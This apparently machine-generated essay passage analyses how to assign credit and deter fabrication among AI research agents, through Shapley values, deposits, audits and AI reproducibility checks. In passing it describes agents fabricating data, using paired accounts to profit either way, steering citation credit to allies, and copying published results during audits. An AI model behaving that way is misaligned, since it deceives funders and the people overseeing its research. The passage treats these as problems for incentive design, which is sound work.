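| A dataset, and a study that needs it | 0 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 10 and 10 |
| Two studies, either of which would have been enough | 20 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |

Leave-one-out credit totals twice the value of a result when two agents were both needed to produce it, and zero when either could have produced it alone. Shapley values always add up to the value of the result, but computing them requires the value of the result for every possible team, and thirty agents can form about a billion teams.

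*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a form of leave-one-out credit to train teams of language-model agents. The method compares the reward for a finished run with the reward after masking out one agent's work. This is practical when a program can score the result immediately, but it can't show what one dataset contributed to ten years of science, because nobody can rerun those years without it.

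Paying by marginal contribution can also weaken the incentive to be honest. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) considers a client who combines forecasters' predictions. It cites a theorem about payment rules that are truthful and never pay one forecaster more because another's score improved. Under the theorem's assumptions, each payment must be a sum of separate terms, one for each forecaster's score. A marginal contribution can't take that form because it depends on how the forecasts combine, so a client who pays by marginal contribution has to give up one of the two properties.

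A credit-sharing rule can lead an agent to choose worse research, even if the agent knows exactly how the rule will share credit. Suppose an agent can reuse another agent's dataset for a result worth 10, or build its own for a result worth 8. The Shapley value would split the 10 equally between the two agents, so the first agent would earn more by building its own dataset (8) than by reusing the other's (5).

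Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that this problem extends beyond the Shapley value. They consider rules that share out exactly the value of the result, give nothing to anyone who couldn't have contributed, and give no extra reward when contributions overlap. No such rule always leads the creator to choose the route that is best for everyone. In the worst case, the only choice that rewards the creator is worth almost nothing to society.

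The creator's incentives improve if the rule also takes into account routes the creator didn't take. In the dataset example, the funder could pay each agent half of the result's value whichever route the creator takes. The creator would then get 5 for reusing the dataset and 4 for building its own, so it would reuse the existing one. But the other agent would get paid even if nobody used its dataset, and somebody would have to work out which alternatives had been available.

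A further option is to infer credit from the papers themselves. Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, ask a language model how much each section of a paper matters, then each paragraph, then each passage about earlier work. If a section has a weight of 0.2, a paragraph has half of the section's weight, and a passage citing two papers has 40% of the paragraph's, each cited paper receives

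0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.02

of the credit. Cited papers pass part of their credit on to the papers that they cite. In a comparison with human judgements of 50 papers, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that simply counting citations was a poor guide and that even small language models did reasonably well. The human judges also estimated importance from the text, however, so the comparison doesn't show that the cited work was necessary. An agent that writes its own papers could also steer credit to an ally by discussing the ally's work at length.

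Automatic logs might be harder to manipulate. Tomašev and colleagues would record every time an agent retrieves or builds on earlier work, and pay royalties along the resulting graph. They admit that exact marginal contributions may be impossible to compute, and that nobody yet has an objective measure of an idea's impact. A log can show that an agent opened a dataset, but not whether it would have found the answer without it.

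### Making fabrication unprofitable

An agent that can leave its debts unpaid loses little from a wrong forecast. Suppose one operator has two accounts. The first moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.99, and the second then moves it to 0.01. If the claim holds, the first account earns 68 and the second owes 460. If it fails, the second earns 460 and the first owes 391. The operator keeps the winning account and abandons the other, so it makes money either way. To prevent this, the funder has to collect each account's largest possible loss in advance.

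These deposits become much larger when few claims are tested. If the funder tests a random 4% of claims and multiplies payments by 25 to compensate, the author of the first study must deposit about 2,290 instead of 92.

The funder can also punish fabrication directly. If an agent gains 10 by inventing data and audits catch it 4% of the time, fabrication is unprofitable only when

0.04 × penalty > 10, so penalty > 250

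An agent with a budget of 100 can't pay that. The threat of losing the whole budget would deter fabrication only if the funder caught at least 10% of fabrications. A deposit of 250 would solve the problem for the funder, but at 5% interest, locking it up for a year would cost the agent 12.50, so an honest agent that expected to earn 10 from a paper would do better not to publish. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own stakes, which favour institutions that can afford to lock up money for a long time.

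Holding the company that runs the agent responsible would help, since it probably has more than 250 to lose. A good reputation can also replace a deposit if an agent caught cheating loses future earnings worth more than 250. That works only if the agent can't start again under a new name, so false identities are a problem here too.

During training, the developer can subtract 250 from the agent's reward even if the agent owns nothing. But the agent would rarely receive this penalty. If it fabricates 25 papers, there is a 36% chance that audits catch none of them, and training would meanwhile reinforce the fabrication. Catching more cases with a smaller penalty should discourage fabrication more reliably, so checks that require few resources are valuable.

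### How much cheaper checks have become

AI agents can now do much of the work of checking a paper. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the text, the main claim and a dataset for each of 180 SCORE studies. The model analysed each study five times, with a limit of five dollars a run. By comparison, a recent human project needed 507 analysts and several years to reanalyse 100 studies.

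The model produced a usable estimate for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of them, but its estimate was within 0.05 of the original, on a standard scale of effect size, in only 24%. In 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the human analysts did 83% of the time. This higher agreement doesn't show that the model is a better auditor, because the original conclusion may be wrong and the human analysts were free to choose other reasonable methods. The model's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but at only 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates.

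In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) made copying harder by giving agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the paper, its results or the original code. In early versions that included the results, agents often copied them, so a funder that pays AI auditors should probably hide the published numbers too. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right 85–91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive".

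Many of the errors seem to have come from vague papers. One paper didn't specify which number in the data stood for Democrats, and two agents guessed differently. When the same agent repeated an analysis, more than a quarter of its estimates changed by over 1.96 of the original study's standard errors. All 48 papers had already passed a human check, so the experiment shows how often agents can confirm good work, but not how often they catch bad work.

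*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 SCORE replications, about half of which had failed. Given the new data that the human teams had used, an agent running GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the humans in 30 of the 39 cases (77%). The agent was much worse at finding new data itself. Suitable data existed online for 19 of the studies, and the agent found everything it needed for only three of those. The other 20 studies were experiments, which required recruiting participants and collecting data. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models would probably search better.

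A rerun can't replace that work. If an agent invents a dataset and analyses it correctly, every rerun will confirm the result. Reruns will also confirm an honest result that arose by chance. If the funder settled its questions with reruns, the author of either paper would earn 47. Routine reruns would make it riskier to misreport an analysis, but a dishonest agent could fabricate the data instead.

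New data are easy to get in some fields. Testing a claim that one training method beats another takes only the computing time to train new models with different random starting points, while the tumour question requires treating more mice.
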